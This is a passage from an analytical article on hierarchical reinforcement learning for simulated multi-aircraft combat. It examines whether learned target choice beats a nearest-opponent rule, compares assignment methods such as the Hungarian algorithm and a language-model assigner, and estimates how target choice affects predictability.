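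### Why the nearest opponent can be the wrong target

The researchers attribute the gain to the wider range of tactics a commander has when it picks targets. They did not test a more specific cause. Turning time is a good candidate, because these aircraft turn slowly.

Take an AC1, which turns at no more than 5 degrees per second, with two opponents nearby (the positions are invented):

| | Opponent A | Opponent B |
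|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.5 km | 1.9 km |
| Angle off the nose | 150° | 3° |
| Time to turn towards it | 30 seconds | under 1 second |

The nearest-opponent rule sends the aircraft after A, which is almost directly behind it. At 500 knots, the aircraft flies 7.7 km during a 30-second turn, and A will have moved by then. B is already inside the cannon's cone and within its 2 km range. A target-choice commander can order an attack on B, and the aircraft can fire at once, with a 70 per cent chance of destroying B.

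A rough formula shows how distance and angle trade off:

time to a shot ≈ angle off the nose / turn rate + distance to close / closing speed

At a closing speed of 500 knots, an AC1 takes as long to turn 10 degrees as to close half a kilometre. For the slower-turning AC2, the equivalent distance is about 0.7 km. An opponent straight ahead of an AC1 can therefore be more than 7 km farther away than one 150 degrees off its nose and still be the one it can attack sooner. The formula ignores the opponents' own movements, but it is good enough to show that the closest opponent is often not the one an aircraft can attack first. More agile aircraft would lose less time by choosing the wrong target, and an AC1 that could turn twice as fast would lose half as much.

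This would also explain why the extra wins mainly replaced draws. An aircraft that spends half a minute turning shoots nothing down in that time, but it is not necessarily shot down either. If poor targets mostly waste time, they should lead to draws more often than defeats. How much half a minute matters depends on the length of a simulation step, which is uncertain. A fight lasts at most 50 seconds if a step is 0.1 seconds, but up to about eight minutes if a step is one second.

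The nearest-opponent rule can also interrupt an attack. If a second opponent becomes the nearest while an aircraft is still turning towards the first, the aircraft switches targets and may have to turn back. A target-choice commander can keep the aircraft on its original target by changing the order from "attack the nearest" to "attack the second-nearest".

Speed may also matter. An AC2 can't catch an AC1 that is flying away at full speed. In 30 seconds the gap between them grows by 4.6 km, which is more than the range of the AC2's cannon. The commander observes each opponent's speed and could learn to avoid hopeless chases, while the nearest-opponent rule doesn't use speed.

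The extra wins may also come from attacking more often rather than from choosing better targets. Commanders that could choose targets ordered more attacks, and the pairs in which attack orders rose most tended to gain the most wins. More attacks could turn draws into wins even if the choice of target were no better than the nearest-opponent rule. The two explanations are hard to separate because a commander with a good target available has more reason to attack. The study didn't test a commander trained with attack orders that sent the aircraft after one of the two nearest opponents at random. If such a commander did as well as the target-choice commander, the quality of the choice would be unlikely to explain the extra wins.

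### Why sensing a third opponent made the shared commander worse

The shared commander did much worse when it sensed all three opponents instead of two, even though it had more information and more targets to choose from. With target choice and the assessment reward, its wins fell from 63.7 to 48.2 per cent and its losses rose from 16.2 to 26.3 per cent.

Selmonaj and colleagues suggest that sensing only two opponents simplifies the commander's task and keeps it focused on the closest threats. Sensing more may be harder partly because a commander that chooses targets has to learn when to use a fourth order. But the extra order can't be the whole cause, because an attack-or-flee commander has the same two orders however many opponents it senses, and its wins also fell, from 53.5 to 43.3 per cent. Without the assessment reward, wins fell by 8.5 percentage points for the commander that chose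 targets and by 6.2 points for the one that didn't.

The commander's input also changed, growing from 34 numbers to 44. In a fight of three against three, the ten extra numbers describe the opponent farthest from the aircraft, which usually matters least at that moment. Once any opponent is down, there is no third one to describe. A commander could in principle learn to ignore the extra numbers and then do no worse than one that sensed two opponents, but it has to learn this from a limited number of fights.

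Researchers have found the same problem in other games. Liao and colleagues call it the sight range dilemma, because agents lack information they need if they see too little and have trouble learning what matters if they see too much. In one of their StarCraft battles, teams won 69 per cent of the time with a sight range of 9, 57 per cent with 15 and 19 per cent with 21.

More information can also help. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (2023), a team on a different StarCraft map won 39 per cent of its fights with a sight range of 5 and 63 per cent with a range of 10. The two results are compatible if the best range lies somewhere in between and depends on the task. In the air combat study, two opponents may have been closer to the right number for this network and amount of training.

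If so, better training might solve the problem. Liao and colleagues developed a training method that tries different sight ranges and increasingly uses whichever works best. In a game where agents must cooperate to collect food, it usually began with short ranges and moved to longer ones. On one of the harder versions, teams trained this way scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.34 for teams that had the full view from the start. A commander trained first on two opponents might likewise learn to make use of a third later.

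### The global commander used the third opponent better

Three-opponent sensing affected the global commander, which reads the whole team's observations and gives all the orders at once, differently. When it could choose targets, its win rate rose slightly with the assessment reward, from 59.1 to 59.9 per cent, and fell without it, from 60.6 to 55.5 per cent. Its loss rate hardly changed in any of the four comparisons. The largest fall in wins, 11.6 points, was in an attack-or-flee version, where draws replaced nearly all of those wins.

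Longer lists can help or harm the global commander less than the shared commander, which receives only one aircraft's list at a time. An opponent missing from one aircraft's list is often among the two nearest to another aircraft, so the global commander's input probably already includes information about it.

Target choice helped the global commander most when it sensed three opponents, with gains of 11.1 and 12.8 points. The shared commander gained only 4.9 and 4.7 points in the same setting, the smallest gains in the study. One explanation is that the global commander is a single policy that commands every aircraft, so it can send each one after a different opponent, while the shared commander gives each order without observing the others. With two-opponent sensing, however, the shared commander gained slightly more than the global one. Each design was trained only once, so this pattern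 is less certain than the overall gain.

Coordination does not seem to be essential. The best global commander won 60.6 per cent of its fights, 3.1 percentage points less than the best shared one, a difference that could easily be chance. If target choice helped mainly by dividing up the opponents, the global commander should have had a clear advantage. Choosing a suitable target for each aircraft separately was apparently enough to get most of the gain, at least in fights this small.

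### Tougher opponents and larger teams

The random opponents are poor tacticians because their changes of behaviour have nothing to do with the situation. An opponent that has lined up a shot may receive an order to escape, and one that is about to be shot down may receive an order to fight. While all three opponents are alive, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one has an escape order.

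When Selmonaj and colleagues set the opponents to fight all the time, the best target-choice commander lost more often and its win rate fell to nearly 50 per cent. At least ten percentage points of its usual win rate therefore depended on opponents that sometimes fled for no reason. When the opponents only tried to escape, the commander hardly ever lost. It drew more often, but wins were still the most common result.

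Even the opponents that always fight have nobody coordinating them or telling them when to retreat. A stronger test would put a target-choice commander against an attack-or-flee commander, with equal aircraft on both sides. The study has no such match, so the two can be compared only by their results against the random opponents. An enemy that understood how a target-choice commander picks its targets might also exploit those choices, for example by offering an easy target as bait, which random opponents can't do.

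The researchers also tested the best commander, which had trained only in three-against-three fights, in fights of other sizes. From two against two up to five against five, it won more than half of its fights, with more draws as the teams grew. When it was outnumbered two against four or three against five, it won, lost and drew about equally often. That result is respectable for the smaller side, and it is useful because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) lists robustness in uneven fights among the field's persistent problems.

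Most fights of ten against ten and fifteen against fifteen ended in draws, even though the researchers doubled the time limit to 1,000 steps. The rules make such draws likely, because a team must destroy every opponent to win. If each opponent had a 10 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others, at least one would survive in 27 per cent of fights against three and 79 per cent of fights against fifteen. Among the large fights that were not draws, the commander won more than it lost.

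The 2023 version of the commander improved results for small teams, but as the teams grew, wins and losses became equally common, which is about what Selmonaj and colleagues would have expected without a commander. They gave three possible reasons: the commander saw only three opponents around each aircraft, the opponents' random switches disrupted its plans, and one team sometimes had more of the stronger AC1s.

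The later results cast doubt on the first reason. The 2025 commander senses only two opponents and still wins more large fights than it loses. The rewards and the events that trigger new orders had also changed, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

These additional tests show that a commander with target choice can cope with other team sizes and with opponents that always fight. None of them included an attack-or-flee commander, so it is unknown whether target choice itself helps in those conditions. It might help more in a large fight, where more opponents are nearby and the closest is less likely to be the best target. But the commander can only choose between the two nearest opponents, which leaves out most of the possible targets in a fight against fifteen.

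### The comparison with a policy that has no commander

Selmonaj and colleagues also trained a single policy to replace the commander, fight policy and escape policy. It performed much worse than the fight policy in training and much worse than the commander's team in three-against-three fights. In the three-dimensional simulator, a similar policy won no fights and lost at least 94 per cent.

These results support splitting the work into two levels, but the split contributes less than they suggest. The single policy in the two-dimensional study did not go through the fight policy's five levels of training. Its reward also included a bonus of 0.1 for every step spent more than 13 km from an opponent. A hundred such steps earn 10 points, while a kill earns at most 2, so the reward strongly favored staying away from the fight. The researchers had already rejected a similar bonus for the escape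 policy.

The three-dimensional comparison has a similar weakness. The single policy trained against skilled opponents from the beginning, while the commander started with policies already trained to fly and shoot. Neither comparison shows whether choosing the target helps. The single policy in the two-dimensional study sensed only the nearest opponent, and the three-dimensional commander, which easily beat its single policy, could not choose a target either.

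## What else could choose the target?

In the Swiss two-dimensional study, commanders that chose targets won more often than those that had to follow the nearest-opponent rule. This is evidence that better target selection helps, but an optimisation program or a language model could choose the targets instead of a learned commander. Some research groups have trained other kinds of selectors, and others don't let the learned policy choose targets at all.

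### Calculating who attacks whom

Mathematicians have worked on this choice since the 1950s under the name weapon-target assignment. In the simplest version, a program puts a cost on every pairing of an aircraft with an opponent and looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, write the quantity to minimise as

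total cost = Σ c(i,k) · z(i,k), summed over every aircraft i and every opponent k

where c(i,k) is the cost of sending aircraft i against opponent k, and z(i,k) is 1 if the aircraft gets that target and 0 if it does not. Each aircraft must have exactly one target. In the one-to-one case, each opponent also gets exactly one aircraft. The cost can include distance, closing speed and how dangerous the opponent is.

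Suppose three blue aircraft face three red ones, and the cost is the estimated number of seconds until the blue aircraft could shoot (the numbers are invented):

| | Red 1 | Red 2 | Red 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | 10 | 14 | 30 |
| Blue 2 | 12 | 25 | 40 |
| Blue 3 | 16 | 20 | 22 |

If each aircraft targets the opponent it can shoot at soonest, all three target Red 1. A program could instead assign the pairing with the shortest time to a shot, then repeat this with the aircraft and opponents that remain. That sends Blue 1 to Red 1, Blue 3 to Red 2 and Blue 2 to Red 3, for a total of 70 seconds.

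The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, does better. It subtracts the smallest number in each row from that row (10, 12 and 16), then the smallest remaining number in each column from that column (0, 4 and 6):

| | Red 1 | Red 2 | Red 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Blue 2 | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| Blue 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A complete assignment uses exactly one number from each row and each column. The subtractions therefore lower the total of every assignment by the same 48 seconds and do not change which is best. Since no number in the new table is negative, an assignment made entirely of zeros must be optimal. Blue 2 has only one zero, so it takes Red 1. Blue 1 then takes Red 2, and Blue 3 takes Red 3. In the original table, their times add up to 12 + 14 + 22 = 48 seconds. If the zeros do not allow a complete assignment, the method adjusts the rows and columns to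 create more zeros and repeats the search.

Blue 1 gives up its best target here because it has a good second choice and Blue 2 does not. The Swiss shared commander cannot make that trade directly, because its input does not include the orders it has given to the other aircraft.

The Hungarian method guarantees the lowest total for any such table. Its running time grows with the cube of the team size, so doubling both teams makes it take about eight times as long. For ten against ten, a computer can find the best of 3.6 million one-to-one assignments almost at once. The basic method needs teams of equal size, but later variants don't. Either a central computer must have all the costs and send out the result, or every aircraft must have the same data and run the same calculation. Auction methods avoid this requirement by having aircraft bid for targets over whatever radio links they have,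 but Autenrieb and Ostermann note that these methods don't guarantee the lowest total.

The method guarantees the best assignment only for the numbers in the table, which are estimates. If the table puts Blue 1 ten seconds from a shot at Red 1 and Red 1 then turns away, the chosen assignment may no longer be the best. The table also treats the pairings as independent, although Blue 1's chance against Red 2 depends partly on where Blue 2 is flying.

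### When two aircraft can attack the same opponent

The problem gets harder when several aircraft may attack one opponent and each attack may fail. The standard model then minimises the total value of the opponents expected to survive:

expected surviving value = Σ V(k) · Π (1 − p(i,k))^z(i,k)

Here V(k) is the value of destroying opponent k, p(i,k) is the chance that aircraft i destroys it, and the product Π runs over all the aircraft. Because of the product, a second attacker is worth less than the first. In the Swiss study, the cannon has a hit chance of 70 per cent on an AC1 aircraft and 85 per cent on an AC2. An AC2 that attacks a fresh opponent therefore adds 85 percentage points to the chance of destroying it. If an AC1 is already attacking, the AC2 adds only 25.5 points, so a single number in a cost table cannot represent both situations.

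When two opponents have equal value, these two aircraft should attack one each. On average, 0.45 opponents then survive, compared with 1.045 if both aircraft attack the same one. Attacking the same opponent is better only when that opponent is worth more than about 6.7 times as much as the other. In the Swiss fights, a team has to destroy every opponent to win, which is a reason to attack separate targets.

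The general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites the proof, a 1986 conference paper. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations, since M aircraft can form 2^M − 1 different groups to attack a given opponent, or 32,767 groups for fifteen aircraft. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) describes a way around this called branch-and-price. The program treats each group as a single item to select, starts with a few groups, and adds others only when a side calculation shows that they would improve the result.

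For small teams, a program can check every possible assignment. Three aircraft with three possible targets each have 27 combinations. Ten against ten has 10 billion, so the program needs either a more efficient exact method or a shortcut, such as assigning the aircraft one at a time, each to the target where it adds most. A learned policy can also serve as the solver. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Decentralized Weapon-Target Assignment and Guidance*, Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues (2024) applied both reinforcement learning and a greedy search to a missile-defence problem in which the assignment has to account for what each interceptor can physically reach.

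### A better rule against the nearest one

The most direct test of replacing a nearest-first rule used the tank game *World of Tanks: HEAT*, in which two teams of ten vehicles compete for three to five bases (Peché, Matveev and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic and Robust Task Allocation for Combat Objectives in Adversarial Multi-Agent Environments*). Every three seconds, a program assigns each computer-controlled tank to a base, and separate game software drives and shoots. The game's built-in rule sends each tank to the closest base.

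The replacement begins with a neural network trained on about 22,500 battles between human players. For each tank and base, the network makes predictions, including the tank's chance of surviving there and its travel time. A formula with hand-chosen weights turns these predictions into a score. In the full version, the score also reflects distance and the local balance of forces, and a penalty makes the program less likely to change a tank's assignment. A minimum-cost flow solver then finds the assignment with the best total score. The problem is like the one-to-one problem, except that a base can have room for several tanks.

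The researchers put tanks that followed a new rule on one team and tanks that followed the closest-base rule on the other:

| Score | How the program assigns tanks | Wins against the closest-base rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network's predictions only | Greedy, one tank at a time | 263 of 400 (65.8%) |
| Network's predictions only | Solver | 254 of 400 (63.5%) |
| Predictions and hand-written terms | Solver with extra constraints | 281 of 410 (68.5%) |

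All three versions won clearly, and the differences among them are within the margin of error. Since the greedy version did about as well as the solver, the gain probably came mostly from better estimates of what each assignment was worth. The calculation was also fast, typically taking 23 milliseconds for the full version.

The numbers do not carry over to air combat, because a base cannot turn and shoot back and because human players took part in the battles. But the test has two strengths that the Swiss comparison lacks. The two rules competed directly, and the winning side used no reinforcement learning. The designers can also look up how much each term contributed to a tank's score.

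Selmonaj and colleagues did not run the same experiment in the Swiss simulator, but it would be easy to do. A solver could replace the nearest-opponent rule and assign targets using costs based on turning time and distance, while an attack-or-flee commander still decided who attacks and who escapes. If that team did as well as the target-choice commander, the benefit would come from having a sensible target, regardless of how it was chosen. The solver might even have an advantage, because a third opponent only adds a column to its table, while the shared commander got worse when it had to learn from the extra data.

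### Other policies trained to pick targets

Several groups have trained target selectors. In *Distributed hierarchical reinforcement learning in multi-agent adversarial environments*, Naderializadeh, Soleyman and colleagues (2022) gave each aircraft a high-level policy that only chooses the target and a second policy that flies on the basis of that target alone. They trained the first by reinforcement learning and the second by neuroevolution, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that perform best. The system did better than learning methods without a hierarchy, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of target choice, because the whole structure differs. Several of the same researchers had earlier reported that their neuroevolution system won more than 80 per cent of simulated long-range fights against opponents programmed by people (Soleyman,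 Hung and colleagues, 2021), but that result is also for a complete system.

A patent application with a very similar design, *Systems and Methods for Distributed Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Adversarial Environments* (2022), describes several training schedules, one of which could be used to test learned target choice. In that schedule, the high-level policy starts as a fixed rule that assigns the closest opponent, and the low-level policy learns to fly under that rule. The low-level policy then stays frozen while the high-level policy learns to choose. Comparing the team's win rate before and after this second stage would show how much learned target choice improves on the nearest-opponent rule. The application presents the schedule as a training method, not as an experiment.

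Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-aircraft close-range air combat*, let their high-level policy pick both the target and which of several trained sub-strategies to use against it, which puts it at the top of the ladder of delegation. They found that the aircraft cooperated effectively in even and uneven fights. Because the policy controls both decisions, either could explain the good teamwork.

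In *Enhancing multi-UAV air combat decision making via hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Wang and Wang (2024) split flying and attacking between two learned layers. The first sets heading, altitude and speed using information about the whole battle. The second receives information only about aircraft within attack range and decides whether to attack and which aircraft to attack. The target here is the aircraft to shoot at, whereas in the Swiss system it is also the aircraft to chase. Wang and Wang tested the complete method against other learning algorithms.

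*Asynchronous hierarchical deep reinforcement learning with learnable reward shaping* (Zheng, Xin and colleagues, 2026) has the largest fights in this group, from six against six up to twenty against twenty. Its aircraft can barely communicate. The high-level policy's preferences among targets enter the reward function that trains the low-level policy, so they influence how the aircraft learn to fly. Again, the paper compares its method with other complete methods.

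In *Bidirectional Task-Motion Planning Based on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Confrontation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed components one at a time, but target choice was not one of them. Their agents are small robots that move at up to 2 metres per second in a 30 by 20 metre arena with obstacles. The upper layer decides which enemy a robot should chase or which ally it should support, and the lower layer plans the path. A fixed condition limits the choice of enemy to those ahead of the robot in its direction of travel.

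The design is distinctive because the upper layer receives the rewards that the lower layer collects while carrying out the order, in addition to its own reward for surviving allies and defeated enemies. A target that sends the robot into an obstacle therefore lowers the upper layer's reward. The two layers train together, whereas the Swiss researchers froze the low-level policies before training the commander.

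Wu and colleagues tested teams of five, seven and nine robots against opponents that used either expert-written rules or an evolutionary search, with 100 fights for each setting. With the feedback, the learned team won 81 to 85 per cent of its fights. Without it, the team won 52 to 59 per cent, only slightly more than the rule-based methods won against each other. The upper layer could pick targets in both versions, so being able to choose them helped little until training took account of whether the robot could reach them. The same may apply to the Swiss fight policy, which practised only against the nearest opponent.

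These headline results show that teams with learned selectors can win in quite different simulators, but none of them isolates the effect of target choice. The main evidence on that effect is therefore still the Swiss two-dimensional comparison.

### The Swiss group's three-dimensional system

The Swiss group dropped target choice in its three-dimensional system, where the orders to defend, engage and attack all apply to the nearest enemy. Selmonaj and colleagues reward the defend policy for increasing its distance from that enemy, and the engage policy for getting behind it. Only the attack policy gets a reward for a kill, and the reward is highest for a kill from behind. All three policies get a small penalty for every shot. The commander observes the two nearest enemies, so it can take the second one into account when it decides whether to attack.

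This commander won 90 per cent of its fights at three against three, 87 per cent at five against five and 83 per cent at ten against ten. A version trained with the older algorithm PPO won 88, 82 and 80 per cent. All of these figures are far above the 63.7 per cent of the best target-choice commander in two dimensions, which might suggest that choosing the manner of attack is worth more than choosing the target. But almost everything else changed too:

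| | Two-dimensional study | Three-dimensional study |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Modelled on the Rafale, plus a slower type | F-16 and A-4 Skyhawk |
| Flight | Constant altitude, simple turning | Full flight physics |
| Weapons | Cannon, and rockets on one type | Cannon only |
| Cannon range | 2 km or 4.5 km | 3.5 km |
| Orders | Escape, attack nearest, attack second-nearest | Defend, engage, attack |
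| Commanders | One for all aircraft | One for each aircraft type |
| Opponents' orders in tests | Fight 75%, escape 25% | Attack 70%, engage 20%, defend 10% |
| Time limit in tests | 500 steps at three against three | Ten times the training limit |

Some of these changes, such as the longer time limit, would raise the win rate of almost any competent commander. The cannon is also deadlier than its 80 per cent hit chance suggests, because the chance applies at every simulation step. If each step is the simulator's basic 0.01 seconds, an opponent that stays in the cone for three steps, or 0.03 seconds, has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving.

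We don't know whether this commander would win more if it could choose targets, but the group could find out fairly easily. The commander's low-level policies trained in one-against-one fights, so they learned to fight whichever enemy appears in their observation. To add target choice, the program would only have to give them the chosen enemy's data.

### Leaving the target to ordinary program code

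In *BVR Sim*, the simulator's code picks the target when the policy outputs a request to fire, which Sun and Tan describe as a deliberate simplification. The lower-level commands still have fields for a target and a weapon, so researchers could add these to the policy's controls. None of the experiments so far compares ways to select a target; they test other things, such as how well a policy trained only on the F-16 fights in four other aircraft types.

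Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, restricted the learned policy more tightly. Their F-16s fly in a simulator developed by the Brazilian Air Force and run on a behaviour tree, a hand-written structure of conditions and actions in which some branches take priority over others. Separate branches cover collision avoidance, reactions to threats, formation flight, patrol and the return to base. The learned policy replaces only the node that handles an engagement. It sets a heading and an airspeed and holds them for about five seconds. If a higher-priority branch takes over, the learned policy's part in the fight ends.

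The policy has no output for naming a target or firing. Its reward covers the whole team. The first term grows when the blue aircraft point at the red ones while the red ones point away, summed over all four pairings in a two-against-two fight. A second term rewards a speed advantage over the nearest opponent as well as a good angle. In informal tests, rewards for individual aircraft had produced agents that worked against each other and left the formation exposed.

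Dantas and colleagues trained four learning algorithms five times each, and PPO earned the highest reward. They report reward curves rather than win rates, so their results cannot be compared with those of the Swiss commanders. Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots who watched recordings of the PPO agents recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, as well as "adaptive targeting". The policy cannot name a target, but a policy that steers can still favour one opponent over another by turning towards it. The Swiss attack-or-flee commander has less scope to do this because it does not steer.

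Dantas and colleagues conclude that replacing one node kept the system inspectable. That is plausible for the hand-written branches, whose conditions a person can read. But the engagement node is still a neural network, and it controls the part of the fight where the preference for one opponent over another appears. The researchers also acknowledge that the opponents did not adapt and that the fight took place at a constant altitude.

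### A language model as the assigner

Autenrieb and Ostermann, of the German Aerospace Center, used a language model to assign targets. The Hungarian method needs someone to decide in advance how many kilometres of distance count as much as a given amount of danger, but the right balance changes with the situation. The researchers hoped a language model could weigh distance and danger in context, and also consider how the pairings affect each other.

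The test is a two-dimensional missile-defence simulation in which ten interceptors protect three sites against ten incoming targets. The Hungarian method makes the first assignment. At each later decision, a program prompts gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with the distances, closing speeds, threat levels, site priorities, time left before each target arrives and the previous assignment. The model returns a list with one target for each interceptor. The program checks the format and the target numbers, and asks the model again if either is wrong. After repeated errors, a conventional solver takes over.

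The interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 seconds. The researchers describe the performance of the Hungarian method, mixed-integer programming (which allows extra constraints) and an auction method as "similar or comparable", but they give no figures for the comparison and leave thorough benchmarking for later.

The test could hardly have shown an advantage for the language model. The targets did not manoeuvre, so a good first assignment was likely to stay good. The designers also prompted the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. A program that returned the first Hungarian assignment every time might have done just as well. The approach still depends on the designers' preferences. They expressed the weights in words, without exact values, by prompting the model to favour short distances, high closing speeds and protection of the most important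 sites.

The researchers say the model's choices are easier to interpret because it can add a sentence explaining them, but their own example gives a reason not to rely on that sentence. The sample explanation describes reassigning interceptors 4 and 8, yet the accompanying list is identical to the previous assignment in the sample prompt. The example may only illustrate the format, but it would pass the program's checks, which examine the list and not the explanation. With the Hungarian method, a person can check the answer against the table of costs.

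Speed is another limit, because each reply took 1 to 2 seconds. That is reasonable for interceptors with minutes to fly, but in a dogfight, two aircraft flying at each other at 500 knots each close about a kilometre in 2 seconds, which is half the range of the AC1's cannon. A newer model might choose better than gpt-4o-mini, and a smaller one running on local hardware might answer faster. Either would be worth using only if it beat a solver in fights where the targets manoeuvre and the first assignment soon goes out of date.

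## Does target choice make the aircraft's behaviour harder to predict?

Target choice probably makes it harder to predict which opponent an aircraft will attack, but easier to predict whether it will attack at all. The evidence is indirect. The Swiss two-dimensional study recorded how often its commanders gave each order, but did not test whether anyone could predict the orders. The training method, the low-level policies and an unfamiliar enemy can also change what the aircraft do.

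### Three meanings of predictability

"Predictability" can mean that a commander gives the same orders in the same situation, that an observer can foresee its orders, or that its behaviour stays familiar when conditions change. A commander can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another.

Repeatability depends partly on whether the program takes the network's most probable order or draws one at random according to the probabilities. In the earlier example of a blue aircraft facing Red 1 and Red 2, taking the most probable order would send it after Red 2 every time, while drawing at random would produce an escape in a quarter of cases. Selmonaj and colleagues do not state which method they used in their tests. Designers can use either method with either kind of commander, so target choice need not reduce repeatability. Because the commander has memory, it can also give different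 orders to aircraft that reach identical positions by different routes.

How predictable the aircraft is depends partly on what the observer knows. Even if the commander always makes the same choice in the same situation, a person who doesn't know how it weighs its 34 inputs may still be unable to predict what it will do. Under the nearest-opponent rule, that person can work out the target of any attack from a map alone.

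Stability is whether a commander's orders remain predictable in new conditions, such as a larger team or an enemy with different tactics. A person who has learned to predict the orders in training may no longer be able to when conditions change.

Researchers could test all three fairly easily. To test repeatability, they could restore the same moment of a fight many times, including the commander's memory, and count how often it gives each order. To test foresight, they could show observers a paused fight and ask them to predict the commander's next order. To test stability, they could repeat the foresight test against new opponents. Selmonaj and colleagues ran none of these tests, but their order frequencies and fight results give some clues.

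### Target-choice commanders attacked more often

In all eight pairs of commanders, the one that could choose targets gave a larger share of attack orders. The figures are percentages of all orders:

| Commander | Opponents sensed | Assessment reward | With target choice | Attack or flee only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | yes | 87.1 | 71.1 | +16.0 |
| Shared | 2 | no | 82.2 | 69.3 | +12.9 |
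| Shared | 3 | yes | 84.9 | 76.5 | +8.4 |
| Shared | 3 | no | 91.2 | 75.9 | +15.3 |
| Global | 2 | yes | 88.9 | 78.7 | +10.2 |
| Global | 2 | no | 82.1 | 77.3 | +4.8 |
| Global | 3 | yes | 93.7 | 72.3 | +21.4 |
| Global | 3 | no | 84.8 | 68.4 | +16.4 |
| Average | | | 86.9 | 73.7 | +13.2 |

An observer who always guessed "attack" would therefore be right more often about a target-choice commander. The guess would be right 87 per cent of the time for the best commander in the study and 71 per cent of the time for its attack-or-flee counterpart.

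Part of the difference may come from the number of orders available. A commander that picked orders at random would attack half the time with two orders, two thirds of the time with three and three quarters of the time with four. Training starts from roughly random behaviour, so some of this bias toward attacking could remain at the end. The average difference was larger with three-opponent sensing (15.4 points) than with two-opponent sensing (11.0 points), though with only four pairs of each this could be chance.

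The assessment reward, a small bonus for orders that fit the current geometry, also had less consistent effects on commanders that chose targets. Adding it raised the attack share of the attack-or-flee commanders by 0.6 to 3.9 points. Among target-choice commanders, it raised the share by 4.9 to 8.9 points in three cases and lowered it by 6.3 points in the fourth. A designer would have had trouble predicting the direction of the change. However, some of these shifts may only be differences between training runs.

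### Which opponents they chose

Selmonaj and colleagues counted the targets chosen by four of their target-choice commanders: the best shared one, the best global one, and the versions of each that sensed three opponents. Overall, the commanders chose the nearest opponent most often. They also often chose the second-nearest, especially the shared commander with three-opponent sensing. They seldom chose the third and most distant opponent, except for the global commander with three-opponent sensing, which chose it more often than the others did.

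The best global commander mostly targeted the nearest opponent, and the researchers call its behaviour the "most deterministic" of the four. It was not necessarily deterministic in the usual sense, because its exceptions could still be random. Its win rate was 6.3 percentage points higher than that of its attack-or-flee counterpart, so a commander may benefit from choosing its target even if it rarely chooses anyone but the nearest opponent.

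The researchers found the differences between the four commanders hard to explain. They point out that each choice depends on the particular fight and on what the low-level policies did since the previous order. If the people who built the commanders can't readily say why one prefers distant targets, an outside observer will probably find it even harder.

### Measuring the uncertainty in bits

More attack orders make one part of the commander's behaviour easier to guess, while the choice of target adds something new to guess. Entropy puts both on the same scale:

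H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible order. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0.

The attack-or-flee counterpart of the best commander ordered attack 71.1 per cent of the time and escape 28.9 per cent, which gives 0.87 bits per order. The best target-choice commander's split of 87.1 to 12.9 gives only 0.55 bits. Its attack orders also name a target, so the total is

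H(total) = 0.55 + 0.871 × H(target)

where H(target) is the uncertainty about which of the two opponents it will attack. The result depends on how often it picks the second-nearest:

| Share of attacks on the second-nearest opponent | Total entropy | Success rate of always guessing "attack the nearest" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 bits | 83% |
| 10% | 0.96 bits | 78% |
| 20% | 1.18 bits | 70% |
| 30% | 1.32 bits | 61% |
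| 50% | 1.43 bits | 44% |
| Attack-or-flee commander, for comparison | 0.87 bits | 71% |

The target-choice commander has the higher entropy if it picks the second-nearest opponent in at least about 7 per cent of its attacks. Selmonaj and colleagues describe the second-nearest opponent's share as significant, so it is probably above that level.

The last column gives a different threshold. Always guessing "attack the nearest" is right more often for the target-choice commander until the second-nearest opponent's share reaches about 18 per cent. Between 7 and 18 per cent, that commander has higher entropy but is easier to predict with this simple guess.

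### Limits of the calculation

These figures apply to an observer who knows how often the commander gives each order but can't see the fight, and a real observer would know more. Suppose a commander facing two opponents always attacks the one it can turn towards soonest, and this is the nearer one half the time. Its choice of target would have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two opponents, but anyone who knew the rule and could see the positions would predict every target.

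For an observer who can see the fight, the relevant quantity is

H(order | situation) = H(attack or escape | situation) + P(attack) × H(target | attack, situation)

averaged over the situations that arise. Under the nearest-opponent rule, the last term is zero because the positions determine the target. With target choice it is zero only if the observer has learned exactly how the commander chooses. Target choice could still lower the total by making the decision to attack or escape easier to foresee in each situation. The published order shares can't settle this, because they are averages over all situations.

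The nearest-opponent rule is less predictable when positions are uncertain. Suppose two opponents are 3.0 and 3.1 km away, and an observer's estimate of each distance has a typical error of 0.1 km. The observer will pick the wrong one as the nearest about a quarter of the time. The rule also switches targets whenever a different opponent becomes the nearest, so a target-choice commander that stays with its first target may be easier to predict.

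Small prediction errors also build up over a fight. If an observer predicts each order correctly 90 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of predicting ten orders in a row is only 35 per cent. The next attack is therefore much easier to predict than the course of the battle.

Target choice adds more possible combinations of orders as the team grows. With three aircraft, each sensing two opponents, it raises the number from 8 to 27. If the three orders were independent, the best target-choice commander would send all three aircraft to attack 66 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for its counterpart. Those attacks could take eight forms, since each aircraft has two possible targets. If 30 per cent of attacks went to the second-nearest opponent, the most common form, with every aircraft attacking its nearest opponent, would occur only 23 per cent of the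 time. The orders are not actually independent, because the aircraft are in the same fight.

A target-choice commander may therefore make it easier to predict whether the team will attack, but it probably makes it harder to predict which aircraft will attack which opponent.

### Similar win rates, different behaviour

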